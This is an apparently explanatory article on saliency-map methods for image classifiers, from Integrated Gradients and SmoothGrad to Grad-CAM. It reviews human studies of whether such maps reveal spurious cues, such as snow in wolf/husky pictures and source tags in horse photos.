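Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂S_c/∂x_i, and adding up this rate from start to finish gives the total change in the score. Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one input differs from the baseline, that input must receive the whole difference in the score.

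Completeness also provides a way to check whether there are enough steps, by comparing the sum of the attributions with the score difference. In the example, the snow gets 1.8 instead of 2.0 with 10 steps, and 1.98 with 20. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this comparison each time, and found 20 to 300 steps enough to come within 5%. The method is slower than the plain gradient because every step needs its own backward pass. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, it took 480 milliseconds per picture, compared with 32 for the plain gradient.

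The original paper defines the method for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. The method still works when the classifier is confident in its prediction. The gradient of the probability is then almost zero at the photograph itself, but the path also passes through pictures the classifier is less certain about, and the gradients there make up most of the sum.

Some of the paper's examples bear on dataset bias. For a photograph labelled "cabbage butterfly", the map also highlighted the leaf under the insect. Sundararajan and colleagues note that context may really contribute to a prediction. In a text model that sorted questions by the kind of answer they need, the attributions showed that the name "charles" was a trigger for yes/no questions. Nobody had planted this cue, but the paper doesn't describe a test that replaces the name.

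Several arguments favor Integrated Gradients over other ways of dividing the score. One is that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions, a property called implementation invariance. Gradients and their integrals have this property, but layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the score backwards layer by layer, can violate it. Another argument concerns the path from the baseline to the picture. Many paths are possible, and each gives a complete set of attributions, but Sundararajan and colleagues prove that only the straight line always treats two interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey of such methods, accepts that these results strengthen the case for Integrated Gradients but adds that the method still depends on assumptions, since each proof fixes the class of methods and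 paths in advance.

The assumptions matter when two features work only in combination. Let the wolf score be min(s, a), the smaller of the snow's brightness s and the animal's brightness a, so that the classifier needs both. At s = 0.9 and a = 0.4 the score is 0.4. The animal is darker than the snow all along the straight path from black, so it receives the whole 0.4 and the snow receives 0, even though removing the snow would lower the score to zero. The original paper discusses the same function with other numbers and compares the result with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages over all orders of adding the features. That rule would divide the credit equally here. The paper calls a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but an attribution of zero would seriously mislead a person looking for a snow cue.

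### What the baseline does to snow

The baseline represents the absence of information. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee examine several baselines for image classifiers and argue that each makes its own implicit assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing.

Snow is a good test case because it is white. The factor x_i − x′_i in the formula is zero for every pixel that has the same value in the photograph and the baseline. With a white baseline, pure white pixels therefore get an attribution of exactly zero, even if the classifier depends entirely on white ground.

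The table gives the attributions for s = 0.9 and a = 0.4 from different baselines. They would be the same for pure white snow, at s = 1.

| Baseline (snow area, animal area) | Snow | Animal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| black (0, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| dark grass instead of snow, same animal (0.3, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| white (1, 1) | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| average over random brightnesses between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

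Every row satisfies completeness, so completeness can't be used to distinguish a suitable baseline from an unsuitable one. The attributions in each row add up to a different total. The grass baseline comes closest to showing how much of the score would remain if the same animal stood on a lawn, which is what someone worried about dataset bias wants to know. But to think of building that baseline, you have to already suspect that the snow affects the score.

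Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. Black images and pure noise both qualify, but Sundararajan's team expects black to show edges more cleanly. A black baseline gives no attribution to pure black pixels, just as a white one gives none to pure white pixels. If a classifier recognised wolves by their black noses, a pure black nose would therefore get no attribution. Making one map from each baseline doubles the computation, but it at least keeps a very dark or very light cue from being missing from both maps.

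### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses the speckled look of gradient maps. Smilkov and his co-authors, who introduced it, suspected that the speckle appears because derivatives fluctuate sharply with changes to the image that are too small to see. They gradually added faint noise to a photograph and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed considerably, even though the final picture was indistinguishable from the original and the network classified every picture along the way correctly. Training rewards the network for correct labels but not for smooth derivatives.

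The remedy is to average the gradient over n copies of the picture, each with its own random noise:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇S_c(x + ε_k), with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Fluctuations that are positive in one copy and negative in another largely cancel, leaving the sensitivity that the copies share. *SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little visible change beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which maps how pixels in training pictures influence a later prediction, uses similar settings of 5% to 20% noise and about 50 copies.

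Noise can also move a picture out of a region where the derivative is zero. In the wolf example, the snow derivative is 4 when the noisy brightness lies between 0 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 has a 0.146 probability of moving a brightness of 0.9 into that range, so SmoothGrad gives the snow an average of 4 × 0.146 ≈ 0.59. The animal's derivative is 1 in every copy, so its average is also 1, and the snow is visible again but dimmer than the animal.

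But 0.4 is twice the highest recommended noise level. At 0.2 the average for snow falls to 0.09, and in about a third of runs with 50 copies, no copy reaches the sloping part, so the average is exactly zero. At 0.1 the average is practically zero. SmoothGrad is therefore an unreliable fix for saturation, because it works only where the noise is large compared with the distance to the nearest slope.

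The evidence that the smoothed maps are better is mostly visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 pictures and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, where "coherent" means that the highlights lie on the object rather than the background. Like the 2013 localisation contest, this criterion penalises a map for marking snow even when the network relied on the snow. They also acknowledge that the speckles could accurately reflect what the network does, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still treats this as uncertain eight years later.

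### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass. At each ReLU, it applies the usual gate and also sets negative derivatives arriving from the layer above to zero. It is closely related to DeconvNet, an older method that gates by the sign of the arriving derivative alone and ignores the forward pass. Both are meant to show only evidence for the class.

The first two rows of this table are the two ReLUs of the wolf classifier at s = 0.9, and the third is a unit from the numerical example in *Saliency Maps*:

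| Input in the forward run | Derivative from above | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |

Without the negative path, nothing cancels the 4, so guided backpropagation gives 4 for the snow and 1 for the animal. It takes one backward pass. Unlike the gradient's zero, the 4 shows that the classifier depends on the snow. But it isn't the slope of the score at this picture, which is 0, or the snow's contribution, which is 2.0.

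It also depends on how the network happens to compute its score. For brightnesses between 0 and 1, the same classifier can be written as

S = 2 − 4·ReLU(0.5 − s) + a

This version gives every picture the same score as the original. Its only ReLU has a negative weight, so guided backpropagation always blocks that path and gives the snow a saliency of 0, even at s = 0.3, where the true derivative is 4. The method can also err in the other direction. A network that adds 4·ReLU(s) and then subtracts the same term doesn't use the snow, but guided backpropagation still gives the snow a saliency of 4.

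Sundararajan and colleagues reject the method because, as they correctly point out, it violates sensitivity. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), it gives an attribution of zero at x = 2. However, their explanation is too general. They say that a feature with a zero gradient gets a zero attribution, but the snow in the first version of the classifier has a zero gradient and gets an attribution of 4.

Guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods compared in *SmoothGrad*, which helps explain its appeal. In the same comparison, it was prone to fail on photographs with a uniform background, and snowfields often look uniform. It also seemed the weakest at separating two classes in one picture, so its maps for a dog and a cat side by side looked much alike. Such a map does little to explain why the classifier chose one class over the other.

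### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) stops the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2016) for convolutional networks. Each convolutional layer produces a stack of grids, called channels or feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. The patterns are edges and colours in the first layers, and larger patterns that often correspond to parts of objects in the last.

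The method combines the grids of one layer, usually the last convolutional one:

1. Run the picture through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², … of the chosen layer.
2. Backpropagate the class score to that layer, which gives a derivative for every position in every feature map.
3. Average the derivatives over all positions in a feature map k. This average is the weight α_k of the channel.
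4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and replace negative results with zero:

L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and lay it over it as a heat map.

Take a layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid, where the top row covers the animal and the bottom row the ground. The snow channel is [[0, 0], [2, 2]]. If the derivatives of the wolf score at its four positions are 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, its weight is 0.5. The fur channel is [[1, 1], [0, 0]] and has a weight of −0.2, so more of this kind of fur lowers the wolf score. The weighted sum is

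0.5 · [[0, 0], [2, 2]] − 0.2 · [[1, 1], [0, 0]] = [[−0.2, −0.2], [1, 1]]

and after the ReLU it is [[0, 0], [1, 1]]. The heat map marks the ground and leaves the animal dark.

The map is coarse because the network's last layers have low spatial resolution. A typical network reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a final 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. The smooth outlines in published heat maps come from enlarging this grid to the size of the image. A small cue, such as a watermark, may occupy only a fraction of one cell.

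The same coarseness makes the maps easier to read. A deep channel responds to a pattern that people may well have a name for, and averaging the derivatives over all positions removes most of the fluctuation that makes pixel maps speckled. The resulting map shows one or two blobs about the size of an animal or a stretch of ground, and most people can say what they cover.

Several steps discard information. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class, so the map in the example doesn't show that the fur counted against "wolf". Averaging can also erase a channel. If the derivatives for the snow channel were −1 in the top row and 1 in the bottom row, its weight would be zero and the snow would disappear from the map, even though the snow lies in the bottom row, where increasing it would raise the score. (This can't happen at the last layer of a network that averages each final feature map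 and applies a linear model, because all positions within a channel then have the same derivative.) Programs also usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1 before display, which makes a faint map look as intense as a strong one.

A short companion paper, *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016), presents Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged heat map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. The result combines fine detail with regions specific to one class, but the detail has the faults of guided backpropagation. The paper reports that these pictures helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one when both made the same predictions. However, picking the stronger of two networks is easier than naming the cue a single network relies on.

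*Saliency Maps* shows how far the methods can disagree. A standard network labelled a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad highlighted the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlighted only the area of the book. Either something about the book contributed to the network's "greyhound" label or Grad-CAM was wrong, and we can't tell which from the maps alone.

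### What each method measures

The snow and animal columns are for the picture with s = 0.9 and a = 0.4. The times are averages over the eight networks in Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, which did not include guided backpropagation.

| Method | What a value measures | Snow | Animal | Gradients needed | Time per map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | change in the score per small change in the pixel | 0 | 1 | 1 | 32 ms |
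| Gradient times input | the pixel's term in the local linear approximation | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 22 ms |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | the pixel's share of the score difference from a black picture | 2.0 | 0.4 | 20–300 | 480 ms |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.4 | average sensitivity over noisy copies | 0.59 | 1 | about 50 | 21 ms |
| Guided backpropagation | sum over paths with only positive derivatives at the ReLUs | 4 | 1 | 1 | – |
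| Grad-CAM | weighted strength of deep patterns in a region | – | – | 1, down to a late layer | 27 ms |

The rows measure different things, so values can only be compared within a row. The small time differences between the fast methods are unreliable. Gradient times input can't really be faster than the raw gradient, because it has to compute that gradient too, and 21 milliseconds is surprisingly little for SmoothGrad, which needs a gradient for every noisy copy of the image. The gap between these methods and Integrated Gradients is large enough to be credible.

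### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A standard one cuts the picture into patches of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. Each layer mixes information between all the tokens through a mechanism called attention. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the others, and the network computes the class scores from it alone.

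The input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad work unchanged on vision transformers, because they need only the derivatives of a score with respect to the pixels. Guided backpropagation doesn't, because it relies on the ReLUs found in older networks, and standard vision transformers use a smooth function called GELU instead.

A method that runs on both convolutional networks and transformers may produce different-looking maps on each. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods on 1,000 photographs and checked how often the brightest point of a map fell inside a box around the object. A random point does so 61% of the time. The table shows their results for a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a standard vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a transformer with linear attention, which needs less computation (EfficientViT-B2).

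| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 82% | 65% | 66% |
| Gradient times input | 86% | 64% | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92% | 64% | 90% |
| SmoothGrad | 97% | 85% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 55% |

On the standard transformer, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are barely better than chance, and on the third network Grad-CAM is worse than chance. The box test is lenient, however. Only 58% of the Grad-CAM map's total brightness lay within the object's exact outline on ResNet-50, and 56% on ViT-B/16, against 18% for a random map. Both tests measure agreement with the object's position. A third test, meant to measure faithfulness by altering pixels and observing the output, showed no significant difference between the methods (p = 0.57). The benchmark therefore shows that a method's performance on convolutional networks does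 not reliably predict its performance on transformers, but it does not show which method to trust on transformers.

Grad-CAM needs the most adaptation. The usual recipe drops the class token and arranges the remaining tokens in their original positions, which gives a 14 by 14 grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each token is a list of numbers, and each position in that list serves as a channel. The choice of layer matters because after the last layer the class scores depend only on the class token, so the derivatives for all the patches are zero and the map is blank. For ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues followed a common software library and used the tokens entering the last block of layers, before its attention step.

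This is one choice among many. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six places in each block from which a program can take the values, and two ways of computing the weights, from the derivatives of the patches or of the class token. In ViT-B/16, which has 12 blocks, these options already give 144 possible maps for one picture and one class. They computed these maps for a correctly classified photograph of a terrier. Some maps concentrated on the dog, others on its surroundings, and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last layer.

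They also read 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers. Only 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had done so, while 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. The papers came from a few publicly accessible venues, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. A near-negative map of a wolf in a snowfield highlights the snow, so it looks like evidence that the classifier relies on snow. Unless the researchers state which layer, values and weights they used, a reader can't tell whether another of the 144 maps would have highlighted the wolf.

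## The wolf and husky task repeated with gradient maps

The 2016 experiment used LIME and had no group that saw the pictures without explanations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) gave people gradient maps of a classifier biased by the background and tested whether they could predict what the classifier would do better than people who saw no maps.

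### Predicting the classifier

The test is based on the idea that a person who understands how a classifier decides can predict its output for a new picture. Participants first study some pictures, each with the classifier's prediction and a map. They then look at new pictures, without predictions or maps, and say which class the classifier will choose. An answer is correct if it matches the classifier's output, even when the classifier misidentifies the animal.

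The measure, called utility, compares their accuracy with that of people who studied the same pictures and predictions without maps:

utility = average accuracy after training with maps / average accuracy after training without maps

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference, and a value below 1 means people did worse with them. Colin and colleagues hide the maps during the test because people could otherwise infer the prediction from a map without learning anything about the classifier, for example if a method happened to produce differently shaped maps for the two classes.

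For the snow task, the researchers trained an Inception network on wolf and husky pictures similar to the 2016 set. They analysed the answers of 242 people from an online work platform who had passed a practice session, a quiz about the instructions and an attention check in each test. Each person was in only one of eight groups of about 30. Six groups saw maps from six different methods, and a seventh saw none. The eighth, a control group, saw maps that marked whatever stands out to the eye and had nothing to do with the classifier. This group shows whether people do better simply because any map makes them look more carefully.

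Participants completed three sessions, each with five training pictures followed by seven test pictures. Half of the predictions they saw were wrong, so someone who just named the animal would be right about half the time. Someone who had worked out that the background determined the prediction could get all 21 test pictures right.

The evidence that this network relied on the background is weaker than in 2016, when the researchers described their classifier's predictions on 60 further pictures. Colin and colleagues introduced the background cue through their choice of training pictures. They write in their appendix that the model "seems to focus on the background", but they report no intervention test.

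### How much the maps helped

Five of the six methods use gradients. The sixth, occlusion, slides a patch over the picture and records how much the class score falls at each position. The table gives the share of correct predictions in each session, with averages calculated from the published figures:

| Maps during training | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Average | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
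| none | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 61.6% | 1 |
| control | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 58.6% | 0.95 |
| input gradient | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 65.6% | 1.06 |
| gradient times input | 65.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% | 65.7% | 1.06 |
| Integrated Gradients | 67.4% | 72.8% | 73.2% | 71.1% | 1.15 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 1.20 |
| occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 74.9% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 82.5% | 1.34 |

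People who had seen no maps got about 13 of the 21 test pictures right on average, compared with about 14 for those who had seen plain gradient maps and about 17 for those who had seen Grad-CAM maps. Only Grad-CAM (p < 0.001), occlusion (p = 0.01) and SmoothGrad (p = 0.034) were significantly better than no maps. The Grad-CAM group was also the fastest, averaging 169 seconds against 208 to 221 for the groups with other methods, although speed and utility were not associated in the other tasks.

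With 30 people in each group, a real but modest benefit can easily fail to reach statistical significance, so the results for Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient don't show that these maps are useless. The plain gradient group started slightly below the group without maps and was ten percentage points ahead by the third session. Speckled maps may take practice to read, or the change may be due to chance, since each session's figure is based on only about 210 predictions per group.

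The control group did slightly worse than the group without maps. Colin and colleagues take this to suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the gap is only three percentage points and they report no significance test for it. The control maps show what stands out in an image, so they could also easily have highlighted the animal and drawn people's attention away from the background.

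This is better evidence than the 2016 experiment that maps can help people find a background cue, because using separate groups rules out the effect of looking twice. The result is also less favorable to the maps, since even after three sessions with the best ones, people got about one prediction in six wrong, even though the cue fills much of the picture.

### Leaves and foxes

Two further experiments used the same procedure on other classifiers. In one, 240 people learned to predict how a network would sort leaves into the birch and spindle tree families. The researchers chose these families because leaf shape doesn't distinguish them, so participants would need the maps to find the relevant details. In the other, 241 people predicted whether a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, would call a fox a kit fox or a red fox. The network misclassified half of the examples, and nobody knew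 in advance what it relied on.

Bold marks the methods that were significantly better than no maps:

| | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy without maps | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Utility of control maps | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Utility of input gradient | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Utility of gradient times input | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Utility of Integrated Gradients | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Utility of SmoothGrad | **1.13** | 0.93 |
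| Utility of occlusion | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Utility of Grad-CAM | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The plain gradient, which had barely helped with snow, was among the best methods on leaves. In accuracy, it raised the average from 75.2% to 84.8%. (Utilities from different tasks are hard to compare, because someone who starts at 75.2% can reach a utility of at most 1.33, while in the snow task the limit was 1.62.)

Colin and colleagues suggest that the size of the cue explains the reversal. The leaf network seemed to use veins or the edge of the leaf, which are fine details that a gradient map can trace pixel by pixel. Snow is one large area, which the gradient map breaks into many small bright patches, so a person can't tell whether the cue is the whole background or some combination of details within it. SmoothGrad's smoother maps did better than the plain gradient on snow but not on leaves. Grad-CAM struggles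 with fine details because its cells are too large to single out a vein.

The snow results fit this account reasonably well. Another possible cause is saturation, which leaves the gradient at zero where the snow is brightest. If saturation had been the main problem, Integrated Gradients should have done better than SmoothGrad. It did slightly worse (71.1% against 74.0%), but the difference is too small to rule out saturation. The leaf results only weakly support the part of the account about Grad-CAM, because the Grad-CAM group averaged 82.6%, about two points below the plain gradient group.

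On the foxes, no method improved on seeing no maps at all. The Grad-CAM group averaged 53.7%, close to guessing.

### Where, but not what

Colin and colleagues first tested whether the maps failed on foxes because they were less faithful there. The standard measure they used removes the pixels a map ranks highest and records how far the classifier's score falls. Faithfulness by this measure did not predict utility, and some of the methods that scored highest on it were among the least useful. Next they measured the maps' complexity by how well the maps compress as JPEG files. The simplest maps were the most useful in the snow task, but complexity didn't explain the failure on foxes either.

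Their third explanation is that the maps show where the relevant pixels are but not which of their features matter. A map can mark a fox's ears without showing whether the network responds to their length, their colour or how pointed they are. This hardly matters if the marked regions look quite different in the two classes, as snow and grass do, but the location alone is of little use when both classes have similar ears.

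The researchers tested this by cutting out the patches that each method marked most strongly and measuring how similar the patches from the two classes looked. Similarity was 0.24 to 0.31 for wolves and huskies and 0.38 to 0.41 for foxes. Across all tasks and methods, higher similarity went with lower utility, and Colin and colleagues suggest that maps may stop helping above some threshold of similarity. But in their own leaf task, the patches that Integrated Gradients marked had a similarity of 0.41, as high as any fox score, and these maps still helped significantly. Three tasks are also a small basis for a general rule, particularly when they differ in network, pictures and difficulty.

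By this account, snow is an easy case, because the location almost gives the cue away. Even so, a map that marks the ground under a wolf is compatible with at least three rules: the network may look for snow, for anything bright, or for the absence of grass. These rules lead to different predictions on new pictures:

| New picture | "Wolf" if there is snow | "Wolf" if the ground is bright | "Wolf" unless there is grass |
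|---|---|---|---|
| husky on sunlit snow | wolf | wolf | wolf |
| wolf on dark grass | husky | husky | husky |
| wolf on pale sand | husky | wolf | wolf |
| husky on snow in deep shade | wolf | husky | wolf |
| wolf on wet asphalt | husky | husky | wolf |

Colin and colleagues describe the backgrounds in their task as snow and grass. If those were the only backgrounds, every test picture was like the first two rows, and a participant who believed any of the three rules would have got full marks. A high utility would then show that people had learned to look at the background, but not that they had identified the cue. The cue matters for repairing the classifier. Adding huskies in snow to the training pictures would help under all three rules, but a network that responds to brightness might still call a husky on a beach a wolf.

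If the network's prediction depends only on whether there is grass, covering a patch of snow with black should leave the wolf score unchanged, because it adds no grass. An occlusion map would then be dark on the snow and show a response only in pictures with grass. The sign of the gradient would show whether brighter ground raises the wolf score, but the usual map discards the sign. Separating the effect of snow from that of brightness requires changing the picture, for example by darkening the snow while keeping its texture or by replacing it with sand of the same brightness, and checking whether the prediction changes.

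The maps themselves may also be unreliable, because *Feature salience* (2026) reports that, for the models and methods it tested, attributions followed brightness and local contrast regardless of what the model had learned. The methods gave high importance to watermarks even when the network had never seen one in training. Most of the maps closely resembled the output of a simple edge filter or the picture's own brightness.

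A map that only marked bright areas would mark snow for any classifier, so in the snow task it would have pointed participants to the right place by luck. The control group doesn't rule this out, because a map of what stands out to the eye doesn't necessarily highlight bright areas. Maps made by the same methods for an unbiased wolf and husky classifier would have been a stricter control. If those maps had helped participants predict the biased network just as well, the benefit would have come from the pictures, not from what the maps revealed about the network.

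### Adding the "what"

If people fail because the maps don't show what matters in a region, they should do better when an explanation adds it. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, tested this in the same three tasks. All four people who had run the earlier experiments were among them. CRAFT takes many small crops from pictures that a network assigns to one class, records the network's internal activations for each crop in a table A, and looks for two smaller tables without negative numbers whose product is close to it:

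A ≈ U · Wᵀ

Each column of W is a recurring pattern of activations, called a concept, and U records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. The explanation consists of the crops in which a concept is strongest and a heat map of where the concept occurs in a given picture. To rank the concepts, CRAFT weakens them by random amounts and measures how much the network's output varies.

In the wolf and husky task, people who had seen CRAFT explanations correctly predicted 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% of the model's outputs in the three sessions. This gave CRAFT a utility of 1.53, compared with 1.34 for Grad-CAM. With the crops but no heat maps, the utility was 1.38. Fel and colleagues compared their new groups with published figures for the older methods, so participants were not randomly assigned across all the methods.

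These figures are impressive, but they do not fit the explanation for the foxes. If the problem there was missing information about what matters, CRAFT should have helped, but its utility on that task was only 0.87. The gain came in the snow task, where location was supposed to be nearly enough. A row of crops showing sunlit snow also would not settle whether the network responds to snow or to brightness, because every crop would show both.

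*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the wolf and husky task with 161 people, using five, ten and fifteen training pictures in the three sessions, and its result contradicts the earlier one for CRAFT. Its method selects a few internal features that are enough to reproduce a prediction, then uses Grad-CAM to propose the region behind each feature. It accepts a region only if blurring it switches the feature off, which tests the region's effect on the feature but not on the prediction.

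| Explanation | Average accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.2% | 1 |
| control maps | 63.0% | 0.92 |
| ACE (an older concept method) | 68.7% | 1.01 |
| CRAFT | 60.5% | 0.89 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3% | 1.25 |

CRAFT was the best method in the first study but no better than showing no explanation in the second, where accuracy with it was 34 percentage points lower. One likely reason is that Geng and colleagues showed the concepts of all three methods as boxes drawn on the pictures, which makes the comparison more uniform but removes the heat maps of the original CRAFT display. The participants also came from a different platform, and the researchers had adapted the picture sets. In both studies the researchers' own method came first, which is a reason to wait for a comparison by people who have no method in it.

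The rerun leaves the 2021 finding about gradient maps largely untested because it had no Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad group. It may not have tested the plain gradient either. Geng and colleagues call their control maps "bottom-up saliency maps", Colin and colleagues' term for maps that ignore the model, but they cite Simonyan and colleagues as the source. If the control group did see input gradients, its utility of 0.92 would be a second poor result for the plain gradient on snow.

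On the fox task, people in the rerun did no better with any explanation than with none, as in the earlier studies. VisionLogic came closest to helping, with a utility of 0.98. People without explanations predicted 85.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 59.9% in the 2021 experiment, so the rerun's fox task must have been easier and left much less room for improvement.

### When the map is exactly right

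With a real network, it is hard to know whether people fail because the map is wrong or because a correct map isn't enough. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by inventing both the data and the classifier. They showed 200 people jagged curves, each with a peak or a valley at a random place, and told them that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. The peak or valley decided the class, but the rest of the curve had bumps of similar size, which made it hard to find without help. A heat map highlighted part of the curve.

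Four groups saw highlights that overlapped the true place by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 training curves with feedback, they predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Unlike the participants in the snow task, they could still see the heat maps during the test. (Baer and colleagues describe the 2021 experiments as if the maps had been visible there too, which is a mistake.)

| Overlap with the true place | Correct predictions |
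|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. With perfectly placed highlights, some participants did very well while others stayed near chance. The highlights showed where to look, but participants had to discover that the difference lay in peaks and valleys, and many did not. Since the maps were not faulty, this supports the idea that showing location alone is sometimes not enough. Curves have no familiar parts, though, whereas someone who sees a highlighted snowfield can easily name it. The study also had no group without heat maps, so utility can't be calculated from it.

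The accuracy of the maps mattered here, whereas Colin and colleagues found no benefit from higher faithfulness scores. The two results are compatible. Baer and colleagues set the accuracy themselves and kept the heat maps looking the same, while the methods in the snow task also differed in sharpness and complexity. The faithfulness score, obtained by removing pixels, is also only an estimate.

Some participants predicted the classes of the curves well but named the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. The same could happen with snow, brightness and grass. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* found the reverse. Maps made by layer-wise relevance propagation helped people notice some of the features that a network was sensitive to, but gave them "very limited help" in anticipating its output for new pictures. Noticing a cue and predicting the classifier's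 output are evidently separate skills, so a study that tests only one doesn't show whether people have the other.

People's ratings of a map are a poor substitute for either test. In the curve experiment, ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy only in the group whose highlights were fully correct. Researchers still collect such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps from three differently trained networks on whether each map was enough to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. A student could give a map top marks on both questions and still be unable to predict how the network would classify a husky in the snow.

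## Source tags in horse pictures, and searching whole datasets for such cues

In the wolf and husky experiments, the researchers chose training pictures so that the background would mislead the classifier. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues report an unplanned cue in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. About one fifth of its horse pictures came from the same online archive and had a small copyright notice, or source tag, at the bottom or bottom left. One of the classifiers they tested relied on this tag to recognise horses.

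### Two classifiers that were equally good at horses

That classifier was a Fisher-vector classifier, which does not use a deep network. It describes small patches of a picture by the edges in them and summarises how they differ from 256 typical patterns. It makes one summary for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each of four quarters, then passes them to a linear model. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared it with a deep convolutional network that had been trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on PASCAL pictures.

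The table gives the average precision of both, which is 100% if a classifier ranks every picture of a class above all the others.

| Class | Fisher vectors | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| average of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The Fisher-vector classifier performed about as well as the deep network on horses, so its results gave more reason to suspect a fault on sheep. But the two classifiers' heat maps for horses were very different. For a horse picture with a source tag, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector map was brightest in the lower left corner, where the tag was.

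### Cutting the tag out and pasting it in

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, and the bright corner disappeared from its map while the rest stayed the same. The deep network's output hardly changed. They also took a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher-vector classifier correctly did not label "horse". After they added the tag, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

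Removing a cue from a picture shows whether the classifier's prediction for that picture depends on it, but this test can miss a cue when another one is enough to keep the prediction unchanged. Adding the cue to a picture of something else shows whether it can cause a wrong prediction there. Both tests need a check that the editing itself didn't change the prediction, since a retouched corner might confuse a classifier for other reasons. The deep network's result is a partial check for the removal, because the same edit left its prediction unchanged.

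The edited pictures are individual examples, so they don't show how often the tag determines a prediction. A comparison across the test set gives some indication. The Fisher-vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of tagged horse pictures than untagged ones, while the tag made little difference to the deep network. Tagged pictures might be easier to classify for other reasons, since they come from one archive, but the edited examples make the tag the most plausible explanation. It is less clear whether the tag would also make the classifier mistake a car on a city street for a horse, because a meadow is already a typical background for horses.

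The Fisher-vector classifier could learn this cue easily because its linear model has separate weights for each quarter of the picture, so it can give a high weight to a pattern that keeps appearing at the bottom left. The deep network had already learned filters for horse-like animals from ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses. But the two classifiers also learned from different pictures, since the researchers fine-tuned the deep network on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a deep network trained from scratch on the 2007 pictures would have ignored the tag.

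### Layer-wise relevance propagation

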